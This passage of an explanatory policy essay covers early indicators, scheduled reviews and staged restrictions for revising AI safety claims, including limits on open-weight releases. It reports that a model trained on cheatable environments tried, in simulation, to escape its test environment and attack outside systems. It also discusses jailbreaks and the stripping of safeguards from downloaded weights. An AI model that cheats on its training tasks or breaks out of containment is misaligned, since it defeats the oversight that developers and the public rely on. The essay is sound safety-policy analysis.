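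Ideally, an indicator gives a warning before the model does damage. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems. The company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The share of flawed environments that get into training could therefore serve as an early indicator for claims about alignment. When Anthropic overhauled its training environments in April, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed flags as false alarms and left flawed environments in use, so the indicator would have to cover the reviewers' decisions too.

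Reviewing safety claims on a regular schedule is a useful backstop. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). But the Fable 5 dispute and the July disclosures both came between the February and August reports, so a schedule can't replace indicators and triggers that prompt revision sooner.

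### Restricting or withdrawing a model

Revising a document does not protect anyone if the model keeps running as before. The responses CNAS lists range from patching a single jailbreak to cutting off the public, with broader corrections to the safeguards and limiting access to people with a verified identity in between. The Fable 5 suspension shows why a developer should prepare the intermediate steps. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have kept the model available to some of them instead of cutting off everyone for nearly three weeks.

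Other partial measures include removing one tool, shortening the longest permitted conversation, or sending one type of request to an older model. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. It also keeps data from these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

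A developer can restrict a model before a safety claim about it is refuted. Pausing makes sense when the probability of a serious problem, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than the harm of pausing. If the problem would do 100 times as much harm as the pause, any chance above 1% is enough. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and some higher-risk training before it had finished analyzing what went wrong. OpenAI also paused its long-running model before it had new safeguards ready.

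Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded, and anyone who has one can remove the system prompt and classifiers or retrain the model to refuse less. Claims that depend on safeguards then hold only where someone still runs those safeguards, and claims about the model's behavior hold only for unmodified weights. A claim that the model can't do something can still hold, but its margin has to cover retraining and any tools that people invent later.

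The developer can still publish a warning, stop distributing the weights and ask hosting sites to remove them. Cloud companies that run the model can add classifiers or switch to a safer version. These steps help ordinary users more than they hinder attackers, who can keep the old copy. Governments can also protect likely targets. CNAS suggests helping to secure vulnerable systems when a jailbreak lets more people carry out cyberattacks, and this would also work for a model nobody can withdraw.

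Publishing weights requires stronger evidence than opening an API because later corrections have so little effect. A developer can get some of that evidence by offering the model through an API first and releasing the weights only after months of use and attacks. Public weights also permanently change the baseline on Anthropic's severity scale. Once anyone can download a model that gives a certain kind of dangerous help, a jailbreak that gets the same help from another company's model adds no capability and scores zero.
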